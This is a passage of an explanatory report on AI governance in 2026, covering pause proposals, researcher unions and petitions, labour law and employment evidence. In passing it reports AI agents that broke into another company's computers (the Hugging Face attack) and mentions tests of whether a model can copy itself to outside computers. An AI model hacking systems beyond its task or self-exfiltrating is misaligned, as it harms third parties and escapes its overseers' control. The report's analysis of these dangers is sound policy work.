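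Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Each new model can speed up research on the next, and the wait would give people time to study the model before using it in that research. Safety work is exempt under Anthropic's own rule. Training could continue, so laboratories would still build stronger models, but with less help from the newest ones.

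Amodei's position on recursive self-improvement is close to Weingarten's. According to Freedom Bunker, he considers it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI create the next model without people taking part. He also agrees with the unions that federal law should set a minimum and states should be free to go further in most areas. They disagree about whether development should continue while governments write the rules. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". KTVU quotes him as saying that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

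The argument about China depends on the size of the American lead. Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay by every American laboratory would have used up between about a tenth and a quarter of that lead. A six-month pause, the minimum in the 2023 letter, could use up the whole lead if the lower estimate is right. Weingarten's pause has no end date and could leave American laboratories behind if Chinese laboratories kept going. However, the loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from.

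Sanders argues for a treaty. He told the Associated Press that Trump could negotiate with Xi Jinping over AI, as Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev over nuclear weapons. At the UN Security Council on the day the bill was introduced, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice. "The race is not a law of nature", he said, according to Scripps News. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told an audience in January that he would support a pause if others slowed down too, and in February Amodei favoured trying to slow down if other countries did, as Sanders's office recalled in March.

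A treaty would answer the objection if each side could check that the other was complying. Inspectors could count missiles, but they would find it much harder to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or serving customers. The American government announced two days later that it would set up a channel with China for AI incidents and hold further talks, which is far less than a shared limit on training. A more immediate problem is that the bill's American pause would begin at once, before any treaty existed. Sanders and Casar want to use export controls in the meantime, but these can only slow Chinese laboratories. Supporters of a pause therefore need to argue that uncontrolled AI is more dangerous than losing the lead to China, or make the pause depend on a treaty.

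Other opponents emphasise the lost benefits. ITIF (2026), the industry-backed think tank whose president had called the AFL-CIO's state campaign "Luddite-inspired", described a ban as "a profound mistake" that would delay medical discoveries and keep prices higher. Casar replied to such fears that nobody was coming to take away people's ChatGPT. That is fair for products already in use, but it doesn't help someone whose disease only a later model could cure. The strength of the objection depends on how many of the benefits need more powerful general-purpose systems. A ban would not stop hospitals from making better use of existing models, and the bill's threshold would allow new specialised models that need less computing power.

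Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, attacked even Amodei's milder plan, arguing that it would give a great deal of power to a regulator that nobody had made trustworthy. He also argued that large laboratories can afford the lawyers to shape the rules and keep smaller rivals out. Both arguments apply more strongly to the Sanders–Casar bill, which would let officials charter companies and destroy their technology. A pause by itself would give the leading companies less of an advantage than a licensing system, since it would stop them too, but many smaller firms can't afford to train models above the threshold anyway.

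The prohibition on recursive self-improvement has critics. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, supports laws to keep humans in control of AI development, but its writer fears that people are starting to treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, although researchers have done this for years. At Anthropic, Claude already writes more than 80 percent of the code that engineers add to the company's systems. Casar's phrase "AI building AI" might cover that, depending on the bill's exact wording. Weingarten's definition probably wouldn't, as long as engineers really directed and checked the work, so her position may be closer to the essay's than their language suggests.

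Some critics doubt that the developers mean what they say. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that Anthropic first asked for an "option to slow or temporarily pause" on 5 June. The company was preparing to sell shares at the time. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called this rhetoric about "an option they don't actually plan to take", and David Sacks, a former adviser to Trump, wrote that the company wanted the government "to save us from... you" (Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*). The six-week delay partly answers Marcus, since it is a real sacrifice. But METR also estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

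OpenAI's position has a similar tension. Altman told the Security Council that even a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe was not "remotely acceptable". In their essay of 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which assumes that companies will build superintelligence. The AFT and SAG-AFTRA have asked governments to prohibit it until scientists agree that it is safe.

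*Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, takes a more cautious view. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking for the means to slow automated AI research. Fist and Khan think the government should prepare those means now and decide later whether to use them. They favour measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. This approach would avoid an unnecessary pause, but it would work only if officials could recognise the danger in time, and OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had attacked another company.

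Weingarten responds to all proposals for voluntary restraint by saying that "voluntary corporate assurances are not enough", and the companies' record supports her. Sanders's office points out that in 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Competition also puts a company at a disadvantage if it waits alone. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, just before Anthropic announced its delay. Amodei wants Congress to impose the waiting period on every American developer. That would make it binding, but developers could still train the systems that Weingarten wants to stop.

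## Employees of AI companies as organised workers

The people who train frontier models could slow the work without waiting for Congress or their employers to act, if enough of them refused to do it. Some supporters of AI safety have therefore proposed a union of AI researchers. As of early December 2026, researchers at the leading laboratories have mostly signed petitions. No union appears to bargain for them, and there is no sign that any of them have gone on strike.

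### The argument for a researchers' union

Few people can design and run the training of a frontier model, so a company would struggle to replace them if they stopped work. A union could organise at several rival companies. If researchers at every leading laboratory won the same limits at the same time, no laboratory would fall behind the others, which would address executives' frequent objection that competitors would overtake them if they slowed down. The union could also defend members who report dangers.

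The Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* makes a similar case, but the blogger doesn't think researchers need a formally recognised union. If a dozen top researchers threatened to leave, the company would want to negotiate whether or not the law required it. The blogger imagines OpenAI telling its staff to build a model that is harder to monitor, because Anthropic will otherwise build it first. OpenAI's staff could then ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike to stop Anthropic from building it.

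The blogger adds that such deals attract less antitrust scrutiny than deals between companies, so staff could arrange a slowdown when executives could not. This is broadly right if the workers act independently. But in 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against a New York electricians' local that had joined manufacturers and contractors in keeping competitors out of the city. A researchers' union might likewise lose its antitrust exemption if executives used it to arrange a slowdown.

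It isn't obvious that researchers are more cautious than their employers. Supporters can answer that a company that needs its staff's agreement will usually move more slowly than one that doesn't, even if staff and managers are equally cautious. But needing agreement could also slow safety measures. Unions usually resist monitoring of workers, and a laboratory may need to monitor its staff closely to stop someone stealing a dangerous model.

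### Pay, replacement and automation

Technology workers have rarely joined unions, partly because they are well paid and often own shares in their company. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) cites government figures showing that 3.7 percent of workers in computer and mathematical occupations are unionised. Owning shares gives researchers a reason to oppose a slowdown. Someone with $5 million in shares would lose $1 million if a slowdown cut the share price by a fifth. But wealthy researchers could afford a much longer strike than most workers.

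Researchers may be easier to replace than the argument assumes. Those with the scarcest skills are a small minority, and the companies employ thousands of others whose work a colleague could take over. A researcher who quits may also join a rival and continue the research there. Strikes in California and London would not directly affect Chinese laboratories.

Committed organisers may not have the support of most of their colleagues. In November 2026, after four months of talks, British staff of Rockstar Games, which makes Grand Theft Auto, voted against union recognition. Turnout was 93.2 percent, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026), so apathy doesn't explain the result.

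Automation is the most serious difficulty for organised AI workers, as it was for New York's printers. Many researchers would most want to stop recursive self-improvement, but a strike would cause little delay if AI did nearly all the research. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they should organise now, before companies claim that AI can replace them.

The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten thinks automation is a good issue for recruiting union members, because researchers who don't fear a catastrophe may still fear for their jobs. But a union that recruited on that basis might settle for job guarantees, as the printers did, and let the automation go ahead.

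### The petitions of 2024 and 2026

Petitions have sometimes changed what technology companies do. In 2018 Google employees published a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and the company did not renew the contract. JS Tan, a labour organiser interviewed in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, says executives later became less tolerant. In 2024 Google fired 28 employees who had protested against its cloud contract with Israel.

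In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the "right to warn" letter, six of them anonymously, as The Hill reported. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from discussing dangers with anyone outside their companies. They asked the companies to accept open criticism and to stop using contracts that banned it. The letter was a petition, and its signers did not threaten to stop work.

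"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, had far more support. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signers at launch, 267 of them anonymous. The blogger Willison gave the total as 1,324 a few days later. The signers warned that automated AI research might accelerate beyond human understanding or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing that research.

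The employees who signed the open letter did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" played down the danger of extinction. The blogger thezvi replied in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the vagueness was deliberate and had attracted more signers.

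Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Dario Amodei also signed it. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta signed too, but neither company appears to have endorsed it.

According to a count reproduced by thezvi, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and presumably include salespeople and lawyers, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. Even so, the signers were a small minority, and some were executives a union would have to negotiate with.

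The letter was therefore a petition to the government, backed by two employers. Still, it showed that employees of rival companies could agree on a text about slowing AI. Google and OpenAI staff had already signed a joint letter against government pressure to loosen limits on military AI. They wrote that the pressure "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Researchers planning a joint strike would also need to know each other's intentions.

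### Google DeepMind and Alphabet

DeepMind's London staff have come closest to forming a recognised union at a frontier laboratory. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) there voted by 98 percent to seek recognition. Only existing CWU members took part, although several news outlets reported in their headlines that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize".

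The CWU and another union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them for at least 1,000 staff. Google refused but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). If the talks fail, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can force an employer to recognise a union, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). Steinhorn reports that by 1 December the group had grown to about 1,200 and organisers expected a ballot soon. The organisers would win if more people voted yes than no.

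The union campaign by Google's AI workers is mainly about military work. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists demands that Google stop Israel and the US military from using its AI, restore its old promise not to build weapons or surveillance tools, and create an independent ethics body. The workers also want the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. A pause is not one of their main demands, but a researcher could use that right to refuse a dangerous training run as well as a weapons project.

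Google argues that the union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday. This is largely correct if the Committee imposes recognition, because British law then requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. Google could agree to discuss more. Some staff have talked about a "research strike", in which they would stop making significant improvements to products such as Gemini, Google's AI assistant.

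Google has other union members, but they have less power over AI development. UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees* reports that in November the union Prospect won access to about 7,000 of the company's British staff, excluding DeepMind. This access lets Prospect recruit staff but not bargain for them. In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union represents more than 1,000 workers at Google's parent company, though it doesn't appear to have bargaining rights for Google's own engineers.

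That union organised a petition in November against Google's plan to block its search engine in schools that turn off its AI tools. More than 500 employees signed it, according to Engadget's *Employees call out Google over AI Search in schools*. Management had acknowledged the petition but not responded to its demands when Mother Jones published *Google workers tell their employer not to punish schools* (2026).

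| Action | Union action or petition? | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Right to warn", 2024 | Petition to AI companies | No binding agreement |
| DeepMind recognition campaign, 2026 | Union action | Ballot expected |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Petition to the US government | Endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Guards at AI companies' Californian offices, September 2026 | Union action; members authorised a strike | Outcome unclear |
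| Alphabet Workers Union on schools, November 2026 | Petition organised by a union | No response to its demands |

Security guards at the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies authorised a strike in a vote covering about 14,000 people, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). The guards work for security contractors and were not protesting about AI safety.

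### What American law protects

The National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activity", which usually means two or more employees acting together over their working conditions, with or without a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled for seven machinists in Baltimore whose employer had fired them for walking out of a freezing workshop.

The protection depends on what the employees demand. If researchers struck only because they thought a model would endanger the public, the company could argue that the strike was not about their working conditions. Their legal position would be stronger if they also demanded more safety staff or protection for colleagues who report problems. Even then, a company can permanently replace people who strike over working conditions, although it can't fire them for striking. Employees who stay at work and refuse only some of their tasks generally lose protection,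 so a "research strike" in California would be riskier than a full walkout.

The Act also excludes supervisors, including people who use their own judgement to assign or direct others' work, and the courts exclude managers who make company policy. The researchers who are hardest to replace often lead teams, so many of them may have no protection.

Under a separate rule from 1947, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" are not legally on strike, even if their union contract bans strikes. The danger must be at their place of work, and the Supreme Court has required objective evidence of it. A toxic gas leak in a laboratory could qualify, but fear that a model might escape and harm the public probably would not. No court appears to have applied the rule to AI training.

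California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if their job is to assess, manage or address critical safety risks. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, which the "right to warn" signers had requested.

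In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Representative Greg Casar suggested that the company was punishing whistleblowers. If OpenAI's accusation is accurate, SB 53 probably didn't protect the disclosure, because outside organisations are not among the recipients the law lists.

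In 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect employees and contractors who report serious AI dangers to regulators, Congress or their own managers, even if the company had broken no law. Employers could not make them sign away these rights. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

### Refusing a training job

Suppose an engineer at an AI laboratory in California is told to start training a model that will help design its successor. The company's published safety plan requires a test of whether the model can copy itself to outside computers. Nobody has run the test, and she refuses to start the training.

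If she acts alone, federal labour law probably won't help her, because one person's private objection is not concerted activity. SB 53 may not help either, since her job is to run training, not to assess risks. She has a better argument under California's general whistleblower law, which bans retaliation against employees who refuse to take part in violating a statute. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety plans, so running the job without the test may be illegal if the plan requires the test. If it doesn't, she would lose that argument, however dangerous the model was.

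An engineer who refuses work alone might achieve very little, because her manager could ask another engineer. Sofia Liguori, then a DeepMind researcher, protested alone in April 2026 by taking sick leave and holiday to avoid working after Google announced a classified Pentagon contract. She resigned in October, saying "We should have gone on strike this year", according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

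Suppose that 12 of the 15 engineers who can run the job walk out together. They demand the test, more safety staff and a promise not to punish anyone who refuses unsafe work. The last two demands concern working conditions, so federal law probably protects most of the engineers. It may not protect their team leader, and the company could legally hire permanent replacements for the others. If the company fired them illegally, they might wait years for reinstatement and back pay.

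The company would lose money much sooner. If it rented 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a week's delay would waste about $3.4 million unless it found other work for the chips. Managers would have a strong reason to agree, because replacing 12 experienced engineers could take months, while the test might take days. They would have less reason if the three remaining engineers and an AI system could run the job without the other 12.

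## Where the two agendas fit together and where they conflict

Unions and AI-safety campaigners seldom ask for opposite things. More often, a rule that one group wants does nothing about the other group's problem.

| | Unions' workplace agenda | Safety campaigners' agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Lost jobs and pay, surveillance, injuries, unfair dismissal | A catastrophe that kills very many people, or permanent loss of control over AI |
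| Who must obey | Mostly employers | Mostly developers of frontier AI |
| What triggers the rule | An employer's plan to introduce a system, or a decision about a worker | The computing power used in training, or what a model can do |
| Who decides | Employers and unions in bargaining; arbitrators; labour agencies | Regulators, independent evaluators and scientists; governments by treaty |
| What counts as success | Workers keep decent jobs and share the gains | The catastrophe never happens |

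The rules have different triggers because they address different harms. A workplace rule can apply after an employer has made a decision, since an arbitrator can reverse a dismissal and award back pay. Nobody can undo the release of an engineered virus, so campaigners want rules that apply before a company trains or releases a model, while the danger is still only predicted.

Bargaining also suits workplace harms better than catastrophic risks. A union can accept more monitoring in exchange for a pay rise because the members who are monitored also get the money. A laboratory and its staff could not fairly make a similar trade over a catastrophic risk, because nearly everyone at risk would have no part in the negotiation.

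AI safety campaigners will find it harder than unions to demonstrate success. A union can show its members a signed contract, but if no catastrophe happens, opponents of regulation will say there was never any danger.

### A hospital and a frontier developer

A private, unionised hospital in California might install software to decide how many nurses each ward needs. Suppose that, after scoring how ill the patients are, the software recommends four nurses instead of the current five for a general ward of 24 patients. Each nurse would then care for six patients instead of 4.8. In a 2002 paper on surgical patients at 168 Pennsylvania hospitals, Linda Aiken and colleagues found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7 percent higher odds of death within 30 days. On that estimate, the new staffing would raise the odds by about 8 percent, though the study could not prove that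 understaffing caused the deaths.

The nurses' union could demand to bargain over the workload, and a clause on AI might give it advance notice and access to the scores. SB 947 would not help, because the software doesn't discipline or dismiss anyone. The most useful rule is California's nurse staffing ratio, which does not mention AI. Since 2005 the state has required at least one nurse for every five patients on general medical and surgical wards, so this ward needs five nurses whatever the software recommends. A pause in frontier training would make no difference to the nurses, because the hospital already has the software, which needed far less computing power than any proposed limit.

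If a Californian developer were about to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 30 times the limit in the Sanders–Casar bill, that bill would stop the training, but SB 53 would not. Most workplace rules would not apply until a customer used the finished model on its staff. The AFL-CIO's copyright principle is an exception because it might make the training more expensive, but a model trained entirely on licensed books could be just as dangerous.

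| Kind of rule | Hospital's staffing software | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Union contract with notice and bargaining | Applies | Applies only to the developer's own unionised staff, if it has any |
| Minimum number of nurses | Applies | Does not apply |
| Pause above a computing limit | Does not apply | Applies |
| Published safety plan and incident reports | Does not apply under SB 53 | Applies, but doesn't stop the training |
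| Independent testing | Can apply before the hospital uses the software | Can apply if the law covers models still in development |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Can apply to nurses | Can apply to engineers |
| Liability for harm | Can apply to the hospital and the software's maker | Can apply to the developer, but only after the harm |

The last three kinds of rule can cover both cases, but not equally well. Liability is a better deterrent for the hospital. If a patient dies on an understaffed ward, her family can sue, and the hospital or its insurer can pay. If a model helped somebody kill a million people, damages of $1 million per death would come to $1 trillion, more than almost any company could pay. Once the damages from a disaster would bankrupt a company, the possibility of a larger one gives it no further financial reason to be careful.

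The two cases could also overlap. If the software's maker rebuilt its product on the new frontier model, the nurses would depend partly on how the developer had trained that model, for example on how readily its output indicates uncertainty. The developer's test results would then help the union judge the product, if the law required the developer to publish them.

### Would superintelligence replace every job?

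Max Tegmark wants unions to oppose superintelligence because, as Dawn quotes him, it "can replace every human job" by definition. OpenAI's own charter supports part of his case. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of the journalist Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete*, quotes the charter's description of the company's aim, artificial general intelligence, as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Lovely describes such a system as a machine that produces labour itself. If he is right, employers could buy more labour the way they now buy computers.

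But a system that can do a job won't necessarily take it. A superintelligence would need robots to fix a boiler, and for some work it might cost more than a person. Parents may want a human teacher even if software teaches better, and legislators can reserve some jobs for people, as California has begun to do. The claim that AI would take every job is therefore too strong. But unions would have a serious problem long before AI reached that point, because their strikes would lose force, as the New York printers' did in 1974 while most of them still had jobs.

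Tegmark's argument would also justify a stricter ban than the one his institute asks for. The Pro-Human AI Declaration would let governments lift the ban on superintelligence once scientists agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Even a perfectly safe and obedient superintelligence could put most people out of work. Unions that signed to protect jobs would then have to rely on the public to oppose it, and voters might support it if they expected cheaper goods or a generous income without work.

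A more immediate objection is that employers can already replace people with existing models, which a pause would leave in use. In July 2026, Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimated that AI was reducing job growth by 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month, according to the Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact*. If that rate continued through a one-year pause, the total would be 120,000 to 180,000 jobs. The total could well be higher, because most employers have barely begun to use AI on a large scale and would keep finding uses for the models they had.

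A pause could still help unions by giving negotiators and legislators time to catch up with the technology. A contract often lasts three years or more, during which several generations of AI may appear, so a union has to negotiate over tools that nobody has seen. Unions therefore have a reason to support a pause as well as workplace rules, but a pause alone would not protect their members from the software they already work with.

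### What the employment figures show so far

Both agendas draw support from the fear of job loss, so it matters how much AI has affected employment. The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a payroll company. The paper follows the same firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI language models could help with and divides them into five groups.

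They found no widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs.

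This 19 percent gap, up from 15 percent in July 2025, arose mostly because employers hired fewer young workers, not because a fifth of them lost their jobs. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. Their employment declined mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to help them work.

It is much less certain that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim it did, and a second calculation shows why. It covers firms they could follow back to 2018 and compares young workers in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, adjusting for other differences between those occupations.

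| Adjustment | Gap, percentage points | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | ±7 |
| Exposure to rising interest rates | 18 | ±8 |
| Working from home | 15 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 | ±10 |
| All three | 8 | ±11 |

The gap was smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, and exposed and unexposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT. After the full adjustment, the remaining gap could be due to chance. But the adjustment for education may remove some of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the sort of written knowledge that colleges teach.

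Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment instead. They used the government's monthly household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Unemployment in this group is usually almost two percentage points higher in summer, when new graduates start looking for work, so they compared June to August 2026 with the four previous summers. They found no spike, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. They also calculated a broader rate that included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. This rate was nearly two points higher, but it had not risen significantly either.

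Both studies can be right, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café adds to the shortfall in the payroll study but isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also compared 2026 with years in which AI might already have reduced hiring, so they could have missed a gradual effect. They did find some sign that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do remotely.

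Other economists also suspect remote work, because beginners are harder to train at a distance. The Daily Upside reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributed 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work. David Deming of Harvard pointed out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. But in the payroll study, adjusting for remote work reduced the gap only from 18 points to 15.

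Even organisations close to the two movements are cautious about blaming AI for job losses. The Economic Policy Institute, which helped to lead the unions' letter to Congress, notes in *Class of 2026* that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less exposed to AI, and concludes that AI probably isn't behind the weak job market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose chair, Yoshua Bengio, wants superintelligence banned, calls the early evidence mixed. It cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear effect on total employment, but also a study in which writers on a freelance website earned 5.2 percent less four months after ChatGPT's release.

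The AFL-CIO relies on Goldman Sachs's forecast of how many workers AI will displace. By July, Goldman's Briggs had raised it from about 7 percent to 9 percent of workers, or 15 million people. According to the Miami Herald, he started from a historical pattern in which each 1 percent gain in productivity from new technology raised job losses by about half a percentage point over the next two years. He expects AI to raise productivity by 15 percent once employers have fully adopted it. The historical pattern would then put job losses at about 7.5 percent, so a 9 percent forecast requires a slightly larger effect, 0.6 percentage points for each 1 percent gain.

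On Goldman Sachs's podcast, Briggs spoke of the 15 million displaced workers being "reallocated to new positions", not permanently unemployed. The American economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and eliminates 29 million. Absorbing 15 million displaced workers over ten years would take an extra 1.5 million new jobs a year, or 5 percent more than now. Two economists on the same podcast disagreed with him. Neil Thompson of MIT expected slower adoption, with AI taking over parts of most jobs. His colleague Daron Acemoglu expected a real net loss of routine jobs within five years.

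None of this tests Tegmark's claim. Goldman's method assumes that displaced workers can move to other jobs, as they did after earlier inventions, but a superintelligence might be able to do those jobs too. The forecast is therefore a better argument for retraining and income support than for a ban. If AI is the cause of what the payroll study found, neither agenda does much about the problem, because few of the proposed rules protect people whom employers never hire.

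### "Criti-hype" and the charge of distraction

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who works on safety there, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. The socialist magazine Jacobin then published opposite responses to such warnings on consecutive days.

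In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour attacked them as "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour argues that a product that might destroy humanity must be extraordinarily powerful, so investors will want to own it and governments will want their own country to have it first. His argument doesn't require Coxon and Hubinger to be lying, and he accepts that they are sincere. He also thinks they make a basic mistake in attributing goals to language models. In his view, a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, so it cannot develop a wish to survive and then plot against people.

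Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* also complains that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best what it will do to society, and pay less attention to outside critics such as the linguist Emily Bender. In it, Jack Stilgoe of University College London warns that if governments regulate for a "future fantasy", they will "lose sight of where the real power lies".

Unions have their own reason to worry about hype. According to the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, companies use the threat of replacement to make workers accept lower pay and harder work. Some companies that said AI had replaced their staff later quietly rehired them or gave the work to gig workers. Tegmark's line about "every human job" could therefore help a manager negotiating pay and conditions tell staff to settle now because they will soon be worthless. Exaggeration can also harm the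 nurses in the hospital case. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) argues that inflated claims have led to AI being used in health care before it is ready, and make people more likely to trust its mistakes.

Leigh Phillips replied to the sceptics in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). He concedes that technology companies have oversold many products and that earlier predictions of doom came to nothing, but he points out that the boy who cried wolf does meet a wolf in the end. He argues that critics should examine the evidence for a danger, and that a company's interest in exaggerating it isn't evidence against it. He also notes that many of the people giving warnings have nothing to sell, including Britain's AI Security Institute and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who is worried about banks' systems. Phillips wants union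 power and state regulation to work together against the dangers.

Phillips is more convincing about motives, and the July attack on Hugging Face supports him, since OpenAI had an obvious interest in its agents staying where it had put them. The attack also weakens Seymour's point about goals, because a system that regularly breaks into other companies' computers when given a difficult task is dangerous whether or not it has goals. But neither the attack nor Bailey's warning shows that AI could kill everyone, and Hubinger's 10 percent figure is not based on an accepted method. Phillips himself says people can find extinction implausible and still think the danger is far greater than the sceptics allow.

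Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* makes a related complaint that much of the left dismisses AI as autocomplete and so treats the question of its abilities as settled. A union that did this would be badly prepared if those abilities kept growing. Sceptics can fairly reply that employers may replace people with software that does the job badly, so AI can threaten jobs even if it is overrated.

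Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. Their three online experiments, published in 2025, involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, and every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. The experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines, so they don't show whether a legislature with limited time or a union with few lobbyists can pursue both subjects. California's legislature has passed bills on both, SB 53 in 2025 and SB 947 in 2026.

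Lovely thinks the argument over which harms come first is mistaken, because competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability cause both kinds. He points to a dispute in which the SEIU and Elon Musk were on one side and the Democrat Nancy Pelosi and the investor Marc Andreessen were on the other. The dispute was apparently over California's SB 1047. If so, the SEIU is another union that backed a bill on frontier AI. Lovely's theory fits the developer in the earlier example well, since the developer may be hurrying to beat a rival. It fits the hospital less well, because hospitals were trying to save money on nurses long before the AI race began and would continue to do so if it ended.

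### Do unions protect their members at the public's expense?

Economists have long complained that unions protect people who already have jobs and leave everyone else worse off. On AI, critics can point to East Coast dockers, whose ban on automated terminals may raise the price of imported goods, and to Teamsters who want a human in vehicles that may be safer without one. The payroll study strengthens this complaint. If AI reduces employment mainly by reducing hiring, a contract that forbids layoffs protects workers who were at little risk and may make employers even more reluctant to hire beginners. The New York printers' guarantee of 1974 worked in much the same way.

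Unions can answer that many of their demands, such as advance notice, human review and a right to appeal, leave employers free to use AI. Unions also campaign for laws, such as SB 947, that mostly protect people outside unions. And cheaper production does not automatically benefit the public, because a company can keep the savings as profit.

The fairest test of each rule is whether it would still be worth having if nobody's job were at stake. A minimum number of nurses passes easily because patients benefit, and so does human review of dismissals, because software makes mistakes. A permanent ban on automatic cranes mostly fails, although dockers could argue that it gives them a share of gains they would otherwise never see.

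Safety campaigners need to make this distinction too. If they try to keep the coalition together by supporting every union demand, opponents will find it easier to portray limits on frontier AI as another way to protect jobs. Their case is based on the danger of catastrophe, so they shouldn't need to defend the dockers' contract.

### What a shorter working week would leave unsolved

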